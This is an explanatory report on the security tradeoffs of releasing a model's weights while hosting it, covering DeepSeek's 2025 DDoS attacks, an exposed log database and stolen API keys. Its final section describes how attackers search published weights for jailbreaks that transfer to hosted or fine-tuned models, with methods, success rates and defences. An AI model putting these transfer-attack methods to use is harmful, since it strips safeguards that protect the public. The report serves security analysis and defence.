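# Publishing a frontier model's weights while running it as a hosted service: the security tradeoffs

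## What does it mean to publish a model and also sell access to it?

A large language model is stored as a set of files full of numbers, called weights or parameters. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model predicts text well, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Running the finished model is called inference. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word, and puts them through a long series of multiplications with the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one.

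Many developers offer a model as a hosted service, keeping the weights on their own servers and selling access through an app and an API, the interface through which a customer's program sends requests. Others release open weights, which anyone can download. A developer that does both, with one model or with closely related ones, makes a double release. Outsiders can then have copies of the weights while the developer continues to defend a service that runs the same weights or closely related ones.

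Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it, under a licence that permits use, change and resale. Press reports often call open-weight models open source, but many come with such a licence and not with what is needed to rebuild them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases its weights mainly under the permissive MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group behind the Qwen models, uses similar licences for many of them but has not released the training code or documented the training data. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, writes its own licences. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes a clause that Moonshot added to the MIT licence for its K2 model in 2025, which required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more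 than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2". These differences matter little for the security of a hosted service, because an attacker needs the weights and a way to run them, and can ignore the licence.

Size is a greater constraint. The Kimi K3 weights are a 1.56-terabyte download, as Willison notes, which is far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to use a model that large without going to its developer therefore buy access from a third-party host, a company that runs the published weights on its own machines. But a compressed version of a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, fits on one graphics card, according to the Chinese finance site 东方财富网 in *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026).

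### One request through a hosted service

A question sent from a customer's program to a developer's API first reaches the network edge, the internet-facing machines that spread traffic across the data centres and discard obvious junk. The service then checks whether the account's key is valid, whether the customer has paid, and whether the customer has reached the rate limit, which is the number of requests or tokens allowed per minute.

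The text then goes through the filter layer, a set of checks outside the model. These may be rules or a smaller model trained to spot forbidden requests, and they may screen the answer as well as the question. DeepSeek calls its filter layer the risk control system.

A request that passes goes to the serving software, which has loaded the weights onto a group of specialised chips. The software batches many users' requests so that the chips process them together, and it returns each answer token by token. Batching makes the service affordable, but it also means that strangers' requests share hardware and affect each other's waiting times.

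A cache runs alongside the serving software. Many requests begin with text that the model has just processed, such as a long document or the earlier turns of a conversation. The cache stores the intermediate results for that text so the software can reuse them. Prices give an idea of the saving. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that in April 2026 DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million input tokens for its V4-Pro model when the input was not cached and $0.145 when it was, a twelfth as much. DeepSeek has since changed its prices.

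Finally, the service logs who sent what and when, how long the answer took, and what went wrong. Staff use these logs for billing, finding faults and spotting abuse. When the logs include the conversations themselves, they are among the most sensitive data the developer holds.

A weight release opens some of these parts to the public and leaves others closed.

| Part of the service | After a weight release |
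|---|---|
| Network edge | Private |
| Accounts and rate limits | Private, apart from limits that the developer prints in its documentation |
| Filter layer | Private, unless the developer publishes it separately |
| Weights | Public |
| Serving software | Often public in large part; the developer's settings and in-house changes stay private |
| Cache | The method is public wherever the serving software is; the contents stay private |
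| Logs | Private |

DeepSeek made the same distinction about its safeguards in a December 2026 risk policy. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an account of the policy by the Chinese news site 观察者网, explains that the protections DeepSeek builds into its service are not included with the weights. A person who downloads the model can change it and run it without them.

Serving software is the least clear-cut row. A developer that releases weights doesn't have to publish any, but weights are of little use if nobody can run them, so developers make sure popular free programs support them. Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's page on the download site Hugging Face, has ready-made commands for running it with one of these programs, vLLM. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba's model works with vLLM and a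 rival, SGLang. Moonshot also published parts of its own infrastructure with the K3 weights, including low-level code for the heaviest calculations and a library that moves data between chips, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). A developer may run a modified version on its own servers, but an outsider can still often build a fair copy of the middle of the service and study it at leisure, though not the outer layers.

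The public weights are not always the ones behind the API. Alibaba published weights for Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, within a week of unveiling the model. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the original handles images and text, but the downloadable version handles only text. An experiment on such a download may not predict how the hosted model behaves.

### The vocabulary of attack

A customer of the API has black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. Someone who has downloaded the weights has white-box access. They can read every intermediate number the model computes and calculate how a small change to the input would shift the answer. They can do this as often as their hardware allows, with no account or rate limit, and the developer has no log of it.

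A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. A transfer attack is a jailbreak, or any other attack, that an attacker develops on one model and then uses on another. When a developer publishes a model's weights and also hosts the model, an attacker can develop the attack on their own copy and then use it on the hosted one.

Other attacks target the servers or their users. In a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a service with traffic so that real users cannot reach it. A side channel leaks information through timing, traffic size or similar traces rather than through the answers themselves. A cache can create one, because an unusually fast response may mean that someone recently sent the same text.

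Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make small models from their own large ones, but they object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

### Forms of double release

DeepSeek's release of V4 in April 2026 is the clearest example of publishing a model while selling access to it. In a single notice, DeepSeek directed users to its chat site, announced that the API was available the same day and linked to the weights. An attacker could therefore have a copy of the model DeepSeek was hosting from the start. DeepSeek does not always release the weights and the API together. When an updated V4 Pro came out in August 2026, Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, at first found it only through the API and could not confirm that the weights would follow. He later added that the weights, which total 893 gigabytes, had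 appeared. Under the December policy, the hosted service and the weights need separate approvals, ChinaTechNews reports, so a model could be approved for hosting but not for the release of its weights. The policy's standing is uncertain, since 观察者网 found the document gone from DeepSeek's website a day after it was posted.

Moonshot releases API access first and the weights later, on a published timetable. In its Kimi launch post of 23 October 2026, it offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API that day and promised the full weights by 4 November. It met that date, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. For twelve days, outsiders could use the model only through Moonshot's services, as with a closed model. The delay gave limited protection, because Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with further training, and the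 K3 weights had been public since July, so attackers could already practise on a closely related model.

A developer can also publish one model and keep a stronger one closed. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 through its API and its own apps, without releasing the weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). The company said that smaller versions of the series would soon be available (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). Qwen4-35B-A3B followed on 4 December, with open weights and the new generation's architecture. It has 35 billion parameters, compared with the flagship's 2.4 trillion. Alibaba put the small model on its own hosted platform the same day, so that model is both published and hosted. OpenAI had done something similar in August 2025, when it published two gpt-oss models and kept the GPT models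 behind ChatGPT closed.

The public can learn less about the hosted model from each of these arrangements than from the one before, as the published weights go from an exact copy to a smaller, related model. The security of their own service is only one of several reasons developers delay or withhold weights.

### What to weigh, and against what

"Less secure" can mean several things, and a double release does not push them all the same way.

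Attack surface is the set of ways in. It grows when publication makes a new attack possible or an old one cheaper.

Operational load is the computation and staff time that the service consumes. Computation is scarce enough that developers charge different prices for it at different times of day. When DeepSeek (2026) announced the general release of V4-Pro in August, for example, it set off-peak API prices at half the peak rate. An attack that wastes computation therefore costs the developer money even if no user notices it.

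Defensive burden is what the developer has to watch and repair. This includes problems outside the developer's servers, such as a flaw in the public serving software or a fraudulent site that offers the model under the developer's name.

A single event can add to the developer's workload and also make the hosted service more secure. When an outside engineer who runs the downloaded model reports a bug in the serving software, the developer's staff must spend hours confirming and fixing it, but attackers then have one fewer way into the hosted service.

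Comparing an open developer with an equally well-known closed one shows which risks come from open weights. Both are exposed to DDoS attacks, which require only the service's public address, and to staff mistakenly leaving a database open to the internet. The closed developer is safe from jailbreaks that attackers can compute only by reading the model's weights, as long as nobody steals those weights. Other attacks work against both developers but take less effort or money against the open one. For these attacks, open weights should be blamed only for what they save the attacker, not for all of the damage.

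Real closed developers differ from DeepSeek or Moonshot in budget, country and experience, so we would learn little from simply counting incidents at each company. A more reliable method is to examine how an attack works and identify the step, if any, at which the attacker needs the weights or gains from having them.

The comparison holds fame equal to separate the effect of publishing weights from the effect of being well known. It may therefore understate the risk for a company deciding whether to publish, because free downloads help make a developer famous and fame attracts attackers. But an equally popular closed product would attract the same attackers, so withholding the weights avoids them only if the product doesn't become popular in some other way. The distinction matters most for DeepSeek, which became famous and came under attack within the same few days in January 2025.

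## What happened to DeepSeek's service in 2025, and did open weights cause it?

In January and February 2025, attackers flooded DeepSeek's hosted service with traffic and tried to guess its users' passwords. A security company found a database of users' conversations open to the internet, and criminals resold access through stolen API keys. DeepSeek also stopped selling API credit for nearly three weeks because it was short of servers. None of this required a copy of the weights. Publishing them may have contributed indirectly by making DeepSeek famous, but that is harder to determine.

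### From V3 to the January outage

DeepSeek was already publishing the weights of models it hosted before most people had heard of the company. Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that the V3 weights appeared on Hugging Face in late December 2024 without an announcement, when some users could already reach the model through DeepSeek's chat site and API. DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on 26 December.

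R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model, which worked through a problem in writing before answering, and it rivalled OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek again published the weights and offered the model as a hosted service. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. The chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value the same day, according to TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service*.

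DeepSeek's service also faltered that day. In a notice on its status page, the company blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and temporarily limited new registrations to people with a +86 phone number, the code for mainland China. Existing users could still log in. The notice went up just after midnight on 28 January in China, so Chinese reports date it a day later than American ones.

The phone rule made it harder for attackers outside China to open many accounts and send prompts from them. But it also turned away legitimate foreign users, so it would have relieved an overloaded service whether or not anyone was attacking it. TechTarget (2025) reported that the disruption to sign-ups lasted several days. *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns* (Landi, 2025) reported on 6 February that sign-ups seemed to be open again.

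DeepSeek never explained what kind of attacks it meant. Most of the detail comes from two Chinese security companies, QiAnXin and NSFOCUS. QiAnXin's research laboratory, XLab, gave its findings to the state-run newspaper Global Times, which published them in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) and, a day later, in *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). NSFOCUS, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, published its own log in *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025). The log ends on the evening of 28 January.

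| Beijing date, 2025 | XLab, through Global Times | NSFOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6, 7 and 13 January | Suspected floods of web requests sent through proxies | No entry |
| 20 January | Reflection floods | One wave against the chat service |
| 22 to 24 January | Reflection floods | No entry |
| 25 January | Reflection floods | One wave against the chat service, one against the API |
| 26 January | Reflection floods | One wave against the API |
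| 27 January | Mainly floods of web requests | One wave against the API |
| 28 January | Mainly floods of web requests, with password-guessing from 03:00 | New waves against the website, API and chat service |
| 30 January | Two waves from the HailBot and RapperBot botnets | After the log ends |

XLab dates the start of large-scale attacks to 3 or 4 January, but its evidence for those days is the weakest in the table. It saw many requests reaching DeepSeek through proxies, machines that forward other people's traffic, and described them only as suspected attacks. People also use proxies to scrape data or hide their location. The first date on which both companies logged an attack is 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1.

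The logs also only partly explain the outage. DeepSeek posted its notice at 00:06 on 28 January, and XLab puts the peak of that day's attacks about three hours later, between 03:00 and 04:00. The last wave that NSFOCUS logged before the notice began six hours earlier, and the waves it logged against the API lasted 35 minutes on average. The attacks may not have been the only reason the service failed. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro told TechTarget at the time that either popularity or a DDoS attack could explain the problem, but they could not confirm which. *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek*, from Antiy, a third Chinese security company, blames both the attacks and the rush of new users, which had already pushed the servers close to their limit when the attacks came.

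### How the floods worked

In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small queries to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. Attackers can do this with CLDAP, a protocol for looking up entries in a directory (Cloudflare, 2026), and NSFOCUS logged CLDAP among the methods used against DeepSeek on 28 January. Other waves abused the servers that set computers' clocks and the system that lets household devices find each other.

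Such a flood overwhelms its target through volume. A chat service has no reason to receive replies of this type, so equipment at the network edge can discard them without inspecting their contents, provided the connection has enough capacity to receive them. XLab considers these attacks relatively easy to filter out.

Floods of web requests are harder to filter. A computer has to exchange several messages with a website before it can send a request, so the attacker can't use forged addresses and needs real machines. But their requests look like those of an ordinary browser, and the service can't block all web requests because it exists to answer them. It has to accept the connection, decrypt the request and then use details such as how often an address sends requests to judge whether a person is behind it. Every check takes computation, and strict settings lock out customers. A false request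 that gets through uses more computation on an AI service than on an ordinary website, because the model has to generate an answer.

A large part of defending against DDoS attacks is experience of attacks on other people, which a developer that filters its own traffic doesn't have. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) found that nearly 70% of the web-request attacks Cloudflare dealt with that quarter came from botnets it already knew. About another 20% came from fake browsers or had other suspicious features.

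A botnet is a collection of infected devices that an attacker can command together. HailBot and RapperBot both descend from Mirai, a botnet whose source code leaked in 2016, and they spread mainly among cameras, video recorders and routers with default passwords or outdated software. Each infected device contacts a control server. When the server sends out a target and an attack method, thousands of devices send traffic to the target at once. Antiy found nine attack methods in newer samples of RapperBot. Most are crude floods of data or connection attempts, and one is a flood of web requests.

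XLab counted 16 control servers and 118 ports (numbered channels on a machine) in the attack of 30 January, which came in two waves, at one and two in the morning. These figures describe the attackers' command system, not the number of devices or the amount of traffic. XLab also reported that attack commands had risen more than a hundredfold since 28 January, but a command can start a large attack or a small one.

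The size of RapperBot is better known. XLab registered some of the internet addresses that infected devices would try to contact and counted the devices that did. Its paper *Botnets Never Die* gives a peak of more than 50,000 infected devices in a month. The paper also dates the attack on DeepSeek to February 2025 in one place and to the Spring Festival holiday in another, so the date of 30 January, which comes from XLab's statements at the time, is slightly uncertain.

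### The open database

During the floods, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz checked DeepSeek's public systems for weaknesses and found one within minutes. They first listed about 30 publicly reachable DeepSeek web addresses. Most led to harmless things such as the chat page, the status page and the API documentation. Two of the addresses also had open ports that ordinary websites don't use. These ports led to a database that had no password and ran on ClickHouse, a program companies often use to store logs.

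One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. Wiz did not test this because its researchers only checked what the database contained.

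Wiz told DeepSeek, which closed the database promptly, though Wiz did not say exactly how quickly. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, according to *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (Nolan, 2025). It is unclear how long the database had been open, because the date of the oldest entry shows only how far back the logs went. Wiz did not report whether anyone else had found it first.

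The open log was potentially the worst of the incidents for users, because it exposed what they had written, while a flood of traffic only makes them wait. It was also the incident least connected to the weights, which don't contain customer chats, API keys or a list of DeepSeek's servers.

### Stolen keys and a shortage of servers

In February, QiAnXin (2025) relayed a report by the trade publication Dark Reading on criminals who steal API keys from paying customers and sell access to AI models for $30 a month. The criminals had added V3 and R1 within days of each release. In one group's system, researchers found 55 keys that seemed to have been stolen from DeepSeek customers. A working key is worth money even when anyone can download the model, because it gives access to the servers that run it. The report did not trace these keys to the open database.

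Then DeepSeek ran short of servers. By 6 February it had stopped letting API customers add money to their accounts, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025). Customers could still spend their existing balances, as Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand* explains, so the measure limited how much prepaid usage DeepSeek had to serve. DeepSeek resumed top-ups after nearly three weeks, but a representative warned customers that capacity would stay tight during the day, The Japan Times (2025) reported.

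DeepSeek also raised its API prices on 8 February, during the suspension, but it had set the date and the new prices before the rush, in its December announcement of V3.

DeepSeek blamed a lack of servers for the February suspension and did not mention attackers. Because it was still short of capacity a week or more after the floods, it was probably short during them too. This supports Antiy's view that demand and attacks together brought the service down in January.

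### Who was behind the attacks?

Chinese state media said the attack came from the United States (Sankaran, 2025, *Chinese state media blames US for cyberattack that disrupted DeepSeek*). The evidence was mostly the location of internet addresses. XLab traced all the password-guessing to US addresses but found that half of them were exit points of VPNs, services that people use to hide their location. The guessing began about three hours after DeepSeek closed registration to most of the world. XLab thought the VPN addresses might be related to the restriction. One plausible reading is that existing accounts had become worth breaking into because foreigners could no longer open new ones.

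NSFOCUS reported that 20% of the attack infrastructure was in the US, 17% in the UK and 9% in Australia, with more than half elsewhere. In a reflection attack, the victim receives traffic from servers that the attacker has tricked into sending it, so the servers' locations are little evidence of where the attacker is.

The two companies also inferred a lot from timing. XLab noted that the peak on 28 January fell in the early afternoon on the US east coast, and took this as a sign of a cross-border attack that might have been aimed at DeepSeek's overseas service. This is at most evidence about the target. NSFOCUS inferred that the attackers were a professional team because they quickly followed DeepSeek to a new internet address. But DeepSeek had to publish the new address so that its users' devices could find it, and attackers could look it up the same way.

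A firmer American connection emerged in August 2025, when federal prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with running RapperBot. The botnet had 65,000 to 95,000 infected devices and commonly sent two to three terabits per second, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*. Investigators searched Foltz's home on 6 August and took control of the botnet. On 21 August 2026, Foltz signed an agreement to plead guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, the local news site Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported.

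Even so, the case doesn't show who ordered the attack on DeepSeek. RapperBot was for hire, so its customers chose the targets. The Justice Department did not name the victims, as CBS News noted. Its count of 370,000 attacks starts in April 2025, after the attack on DeepSeek. Foltz admitted wiping the records of users and attacks about once a week, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a site run by the security journalist Brian Krebs. The customer responsible may therefore never be identified.

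Money is at least as likely a motive as politics. Prosecutors said RapperBot's most frequent and lucrative customers extorted online businesses, including many gambling operations in China, and XLab found a demand for $5,000 in cryptocurrency in recent samples of the malware. There is no public sign that DeepSeek received such a demand. A "professional" attack also doesn't require a rich backer, since Yoachimik and Pacheco put the price of hiring part of Aisuru, a larger botnet, at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

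XLab's record on this question calls for some caution. Global Times' *Musk's X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek* (2025) reports that, after an outage at the social network X in March 2025, QiAnXin suggested RapperBot might have the support of large organisations or even states. But in the American complaint, an investigator describes two people who split the profits equally. Elon Musk, the owner of X, said that the addresses in the X attack came from "the Ukraine area". If XLab is right that the same botnet hit both companies, observers blamed two different countries because of where its traffic seemed to come from. XLab's counts and dates, which match NSFOCUS's published log on several days, are more useful than its theories about motive.

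### The same trouble without published weights

OpenAI, which kept the models behind ChatGPT closed, had a very similar week in November 2023. ChatGPT and the API failed on and off for about a day. OpenAI's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), shows that staff began investigating around noon on 8 November and that evening attributed the outages to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". The trouble had started a day earlier, as OpenAI was launching new products, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, at first blamed demand, according to The Stack's *ChatGPT says major outages may be due to DDoS attacks*. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, citing OpenAI's support for Israel.

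OpenAI also had to ration access. The Decoder (2023) reported that OpenAI was releasing new features in stages because so many people were using them. DeepSeek took the harsher step of refusing new credit, but both companies limited access because their own servers were short of computing power. Publishing weights doesn't directly add to that shortage, since people who download the model run it on other machines.

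QiAnXin compared DeepSeek's case to that of the Chinese computer game *Black Myth: Wukong*. In August 2024, on the first weekend after the game's release, attackers struck Steam, the platform that distributes it. Players assumed that too many people were online. XLab's *More details on the DDoS attack* reported nearly 60 control nodes, 107 target addresses in 13 regions and 280,000 attack commands. XLab suspected that the game was the real target. If so, a Chinese product can attract a very large attack by becoming a worldwide success, even when no AI model is involved. The March 2025 outage at X is a weaker parallel, because XLab called RapperBot only "one of the reasons" for it.

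The remaining incidents could also have happened to a company that kept its weights closed. Attackers guess passwords through a login page, which closed services also have. Thieves had long targeted OpenAI customers' keys, and Microsoft sued ten people over stolen keys to the OpenAI models it hosts, according to QiAnXin. Any company that keeps logs can fail to password-protect them. Closed developers have also had other kinds of serious breaches. In 2023, hackers got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology, according to The Record.

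These cases show that closed services suffer the same attacks, but not that they suffer them as often as open ones. Yoachimik and Pacheco found that web-request attacks on a sample of leading generative AI services rose by as much as 347% from August to September 2025, but they did not separate open developers from closed ones.

Signs that attackers had used the downloaded weights to develop prompts that overload the hosted model, a form of transfer attack, would have suggested that open weights played a part. Antiy warns about prompts designed to exhaust a model's hardware, but the botnet samples it analysed were built for conventional floods, and XLab described the web requests of late January as imitations of normal users. Even a flood of long writing tasks would have required only access to the service, not the weights.

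### The case for an indirect link

Open weights may still have mattered by making DeepSeek famous. Researchers and companies could test R1 themselves instead of trusting an unfamiliar Chinese company's claims, and they could build products on it immediately. TechTarget listed the model's open-source nature among the reasons for its effect on the technology market, along with its abilities, popularity and low reported training cost. The attention brought more users and presumably more attackers. On this view, the 20-month-old company became a household name within a week of releasing its best model's weights, and had to defend a mass service it had not had time to prepare for.

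The timing of the attacks doesn't show whether open weights caused them. XLab suspected attacks in early January, after DeepSeek released V3's weights and before R1 made the company famous. If those attacks were real, the open weights might have prompted them, but so might V3's arrival on the hosted service, since the model had already impressed specialists. If they weren't real, the record of attacks starts on 20 January, when DeepSeek released R1's weights and the hosted model together.

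V3's release suggests that open weights alone don't create this kind of fame. Its weights were public for almost four weeks before R1 came out, and in that time DeepSeek neither topped the App Store nor shook the stock market. Openness may have helped once DeepSeek had a model that rivalled o1, but a product can become famous without it. ChatGPT was closed, and its launch drew so many people that OpenAI's engineers mistook the traffic for a DDoS attack, according to The Stack.

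The idea that sudden success overwhelmed a young company explains the DDoS attacks and the server shortage better than it explains the database. The oldest log entries Wiz found date from two weeks before R1's release, so DeepSeek was probably already collecting logs this way before the surge in users. DeepSeek's fame prompted Wiz to look, and could as easily have attracted a thief.

DeepSeek also chose to run a popular app. If it had published the weights without offering its own service, R1 might have become just as famous, but DeepSeek would have had no chat site to flood and no log of users' conversations to leave open. Keeping the weights private while running the app would have left it with both risks.

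## Can attackers use the published weights to break the hosted model's safeguards?

In laboratory tests, attackers can use published weights to break the safeguards of related private models. Researchers who searched for jailbreaks on a published model found that many also worked on private versions that had been trained further, even though the researchers had never queried those versions. Tests on real hosted services are rarer, and their results vary widely. The weights add little when ordinary trial and error already gets past a model's safeguards, but they may help a great deal when it doesn't.

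Unlike the incidents at DeepSeek in 2025, a transfer attack of this kind starts from the weights.

### How the search works

A model that refuses a request usually does so in its first few words. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that starts by agreeing tends to go on to help. An attacker can therefore concentrate on those first words.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, write this goal as a formula. The attacker turns a harmful request into an altered prompt x′, usually by adding text to it, and looks for the x′ that maximises

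p(y | x′)

where y is a short compliant opening and p is the probability that the model's answer begins with it. To get p, the attacker multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to each token of y in turn.

With black-box access, the attacker can only guess at x′ and read the reply. A near miss and a hopeless attempt both produce a refusal, so the attacker learns little from each failure. With the weights, they can calculate p exactly and see whether a change has raised it, say from one in a billion to one in a million, even though the model would refuse both times. They can also calculate gradients, which estimate how much p would rise or fall if they swapped one token for another. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist promising swaps, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. With Tan and colleagues' settings, GCG can test about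 250,000 candidates for a single request, and it took around ten minutes per prompt on a small model.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of how to test defences, also describes an intermediate level of access, in which the service returns the model's scores for possible tokens. The attacker can use these scores to measure progress but still has no gradients.

Sending a quarter of a million harmful requests to a hosted service would be slow, expensive and easy to notice. The attacker therefore tests prompts on a downloaded copy and contacts the service only after finding some that work there.

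Researchers measure the result with the transfer success rate, which Tan and colleagues define as the share of attempted prompts that work on both models. The rate includes prompts that failed on the first model, so a low rate can mean either that the attack was weak or that it didn't transfer. GCG, for example, broke Meta's Llama 2 7B on 45% of requests, and its average transfer success rate on models derived from Llama 2 7B was 24%, so on average a little over half of the prompts that worked on the original also worked on a derived model.

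### From a public model to its private descendants

Tan and colleagues imagined a company that downloads a public model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) and sells access to the result. The attacker knows which public model the company started from and has its weights, but never sees or queries the company's version. A developer that publishes one version of a model and hosts an updated one is in much the same position.

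The researchers took eight base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained five variants of each on different datasets: two of general instructions, two of coding and one of mathematics. Without an attack, the variants refused nearly all the harmful requests. The researchers then attacked them with 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and used another language model to judge the answers. The table gives the average transfer success rate across each base model's five variants.

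| Base model of the variants | GCG on the same base | GCG on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B | New method on the same base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 40.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 19.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 9.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 2.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 9.8% | 67.2% |
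| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6% | 21.8% | 85.6% |

The first two columns of figures show the value of having the right weights. In six of seven cases, GCG did better when it searched the variants' own base model than when it searched the two models used for the second column. This count excludes Llama 2 7B, which was one of those two models. The difference was tenfold for Qwen2.5. Only for DeepSeek 7B did GCG do slightly worse with the variants' own base.

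The last column shows the researchers' own method, Probe-Guided Projection, which directs the search towards prompts that a linear probe marks as likely to survive fine-tuning. The researchers trained the probe, a very simple classifier, to predict which jailbreaks would survive, using only the base model's internal activations as it processed each prompt. In the deeper layers of Llama 2 7B, the probe was right about 75% of the time or more, even for a variant that it had not been trained on. The base model therefore contains information about which of its weaknesses will carry over to models fine-tuned from it.

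Most of the successful answers were real failures of the safeguards, not mistakes by the judging model. Two people read 50 of these answers and found specific harmful content in 37 and vaguer content in the other 13.

Having the matching base model also matters less with the stronger method. When the researchers searched on one company's model and attacked variants of another's, the success rate was often still above 60%, although the matching base usually did better. Publishing weights therefore helps an attacker less than the last column suggests, because another company's open model may partly substitute for the published one.

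Ordinary defences did little against the new method. A filter that rejects unnatural text can catch the gibberish that GCG tends to produce, but it stopped none of the new method's prompts. "Circuit breakers", which alter a model's internal processing to disrupt harmful answers, reduced the attack's success rate on the DeepSeek variants only from 89% to 67%.

Tan and colleagues propose a defence called PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning, the developer secretly rearranges the base model's weights without changing any of its answers, for instance by reordering the units within a layer and reordering the next layer to match. Fine-tuning then starts from an arrangement that the attacker doesn't have. Attack success rates fell to between 16% and 34%, with little loss of quality on ordinary tasks. The researchers also tested attacks that guess the secret arrangement. The best of ten guesses had a success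 rate of about 30% on average, and each guess took around 12 hours on a graphics chip.

The rearranged model gives the same answers as before, so all of the protection must come from the fine-tuning that follows. PGP-Guard therefore does not protect a developer that hosts exactly the weights it publishes.

### Why some jailbreaks carry over and others don't

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a general rule for when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They gave 20 open models 10,329 known jailbreak prompts, collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, and scored how harmful and useful the answers were. They measured a jailbreak's strength by its average score on the first model, and counted it as succeeding on the second if the best of that model's ten answers scored above a threshold.

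The researchers measured how similar two models were using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. A jailbreak's strength on the first model better predicted its success on the second when the models were more similar. All highly similar pairs shared jailbreaks, as did some dissimilar pairs. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

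If this rule holds for hosted models, publishing the weights of a hosted model gives attackers close to the best possible starting point, because the published and hosted versions are more alike than almost any two different models.

*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a plain attack built on one model can fail even on a closely related one. The researchers used Alibaba's Qwen2-VL models, which accept images and text, and adjusted an image's pixels until the image made the model comply. These images worked 85% to 99% of the time on the published 7-billion-parameter model. They never worked after the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on a safety dataset, but still worked 41% to 71% of the time when the researchers retrained only the language part. The attack depended on exactly how the vision part turned pixels into numbers, so retraining that part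 made the attack fail.

Wang and colleagues then added random noise to the weights of the vision part during the search, so the image had to work on many slightly different models. The new images succeeded 86.5% of the time on the fully retrained model, compared with 1.9% without the noise. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the target phrase and no refusal wording, which doesn't prove that the answer was harmful. But in a separate test, the images raised the share of toxic text in the model's output from 5% to 49%.

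The two fine-tuning studies disagree less than they seem to. In both, fine-tuning made plain attacks much less effective, but attacks designed to survive it kept most of their effectiveness. A developer that tests its updated model only with old jailbreaks could conclude that the update had solved the problem, when a slightly more careful attacker would still get past the safeguards.

### When the hosted model is identical

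If DeepSeek hosts the same V4 weights that it publishes, a prompt that works on a downloaded copy runs on the same model on the server. The results may still differ, because the developer may add its own instructions before the user's text and the software picks tokens partly at random. The service may also store the weights at a lower numerical precision to save memory, but this hardly matters. When Tan and colleagues compressed a Llama 2 7B variant, their attack succeeded 66% or 70% of the time, depending on the compression, compared with 69% before.

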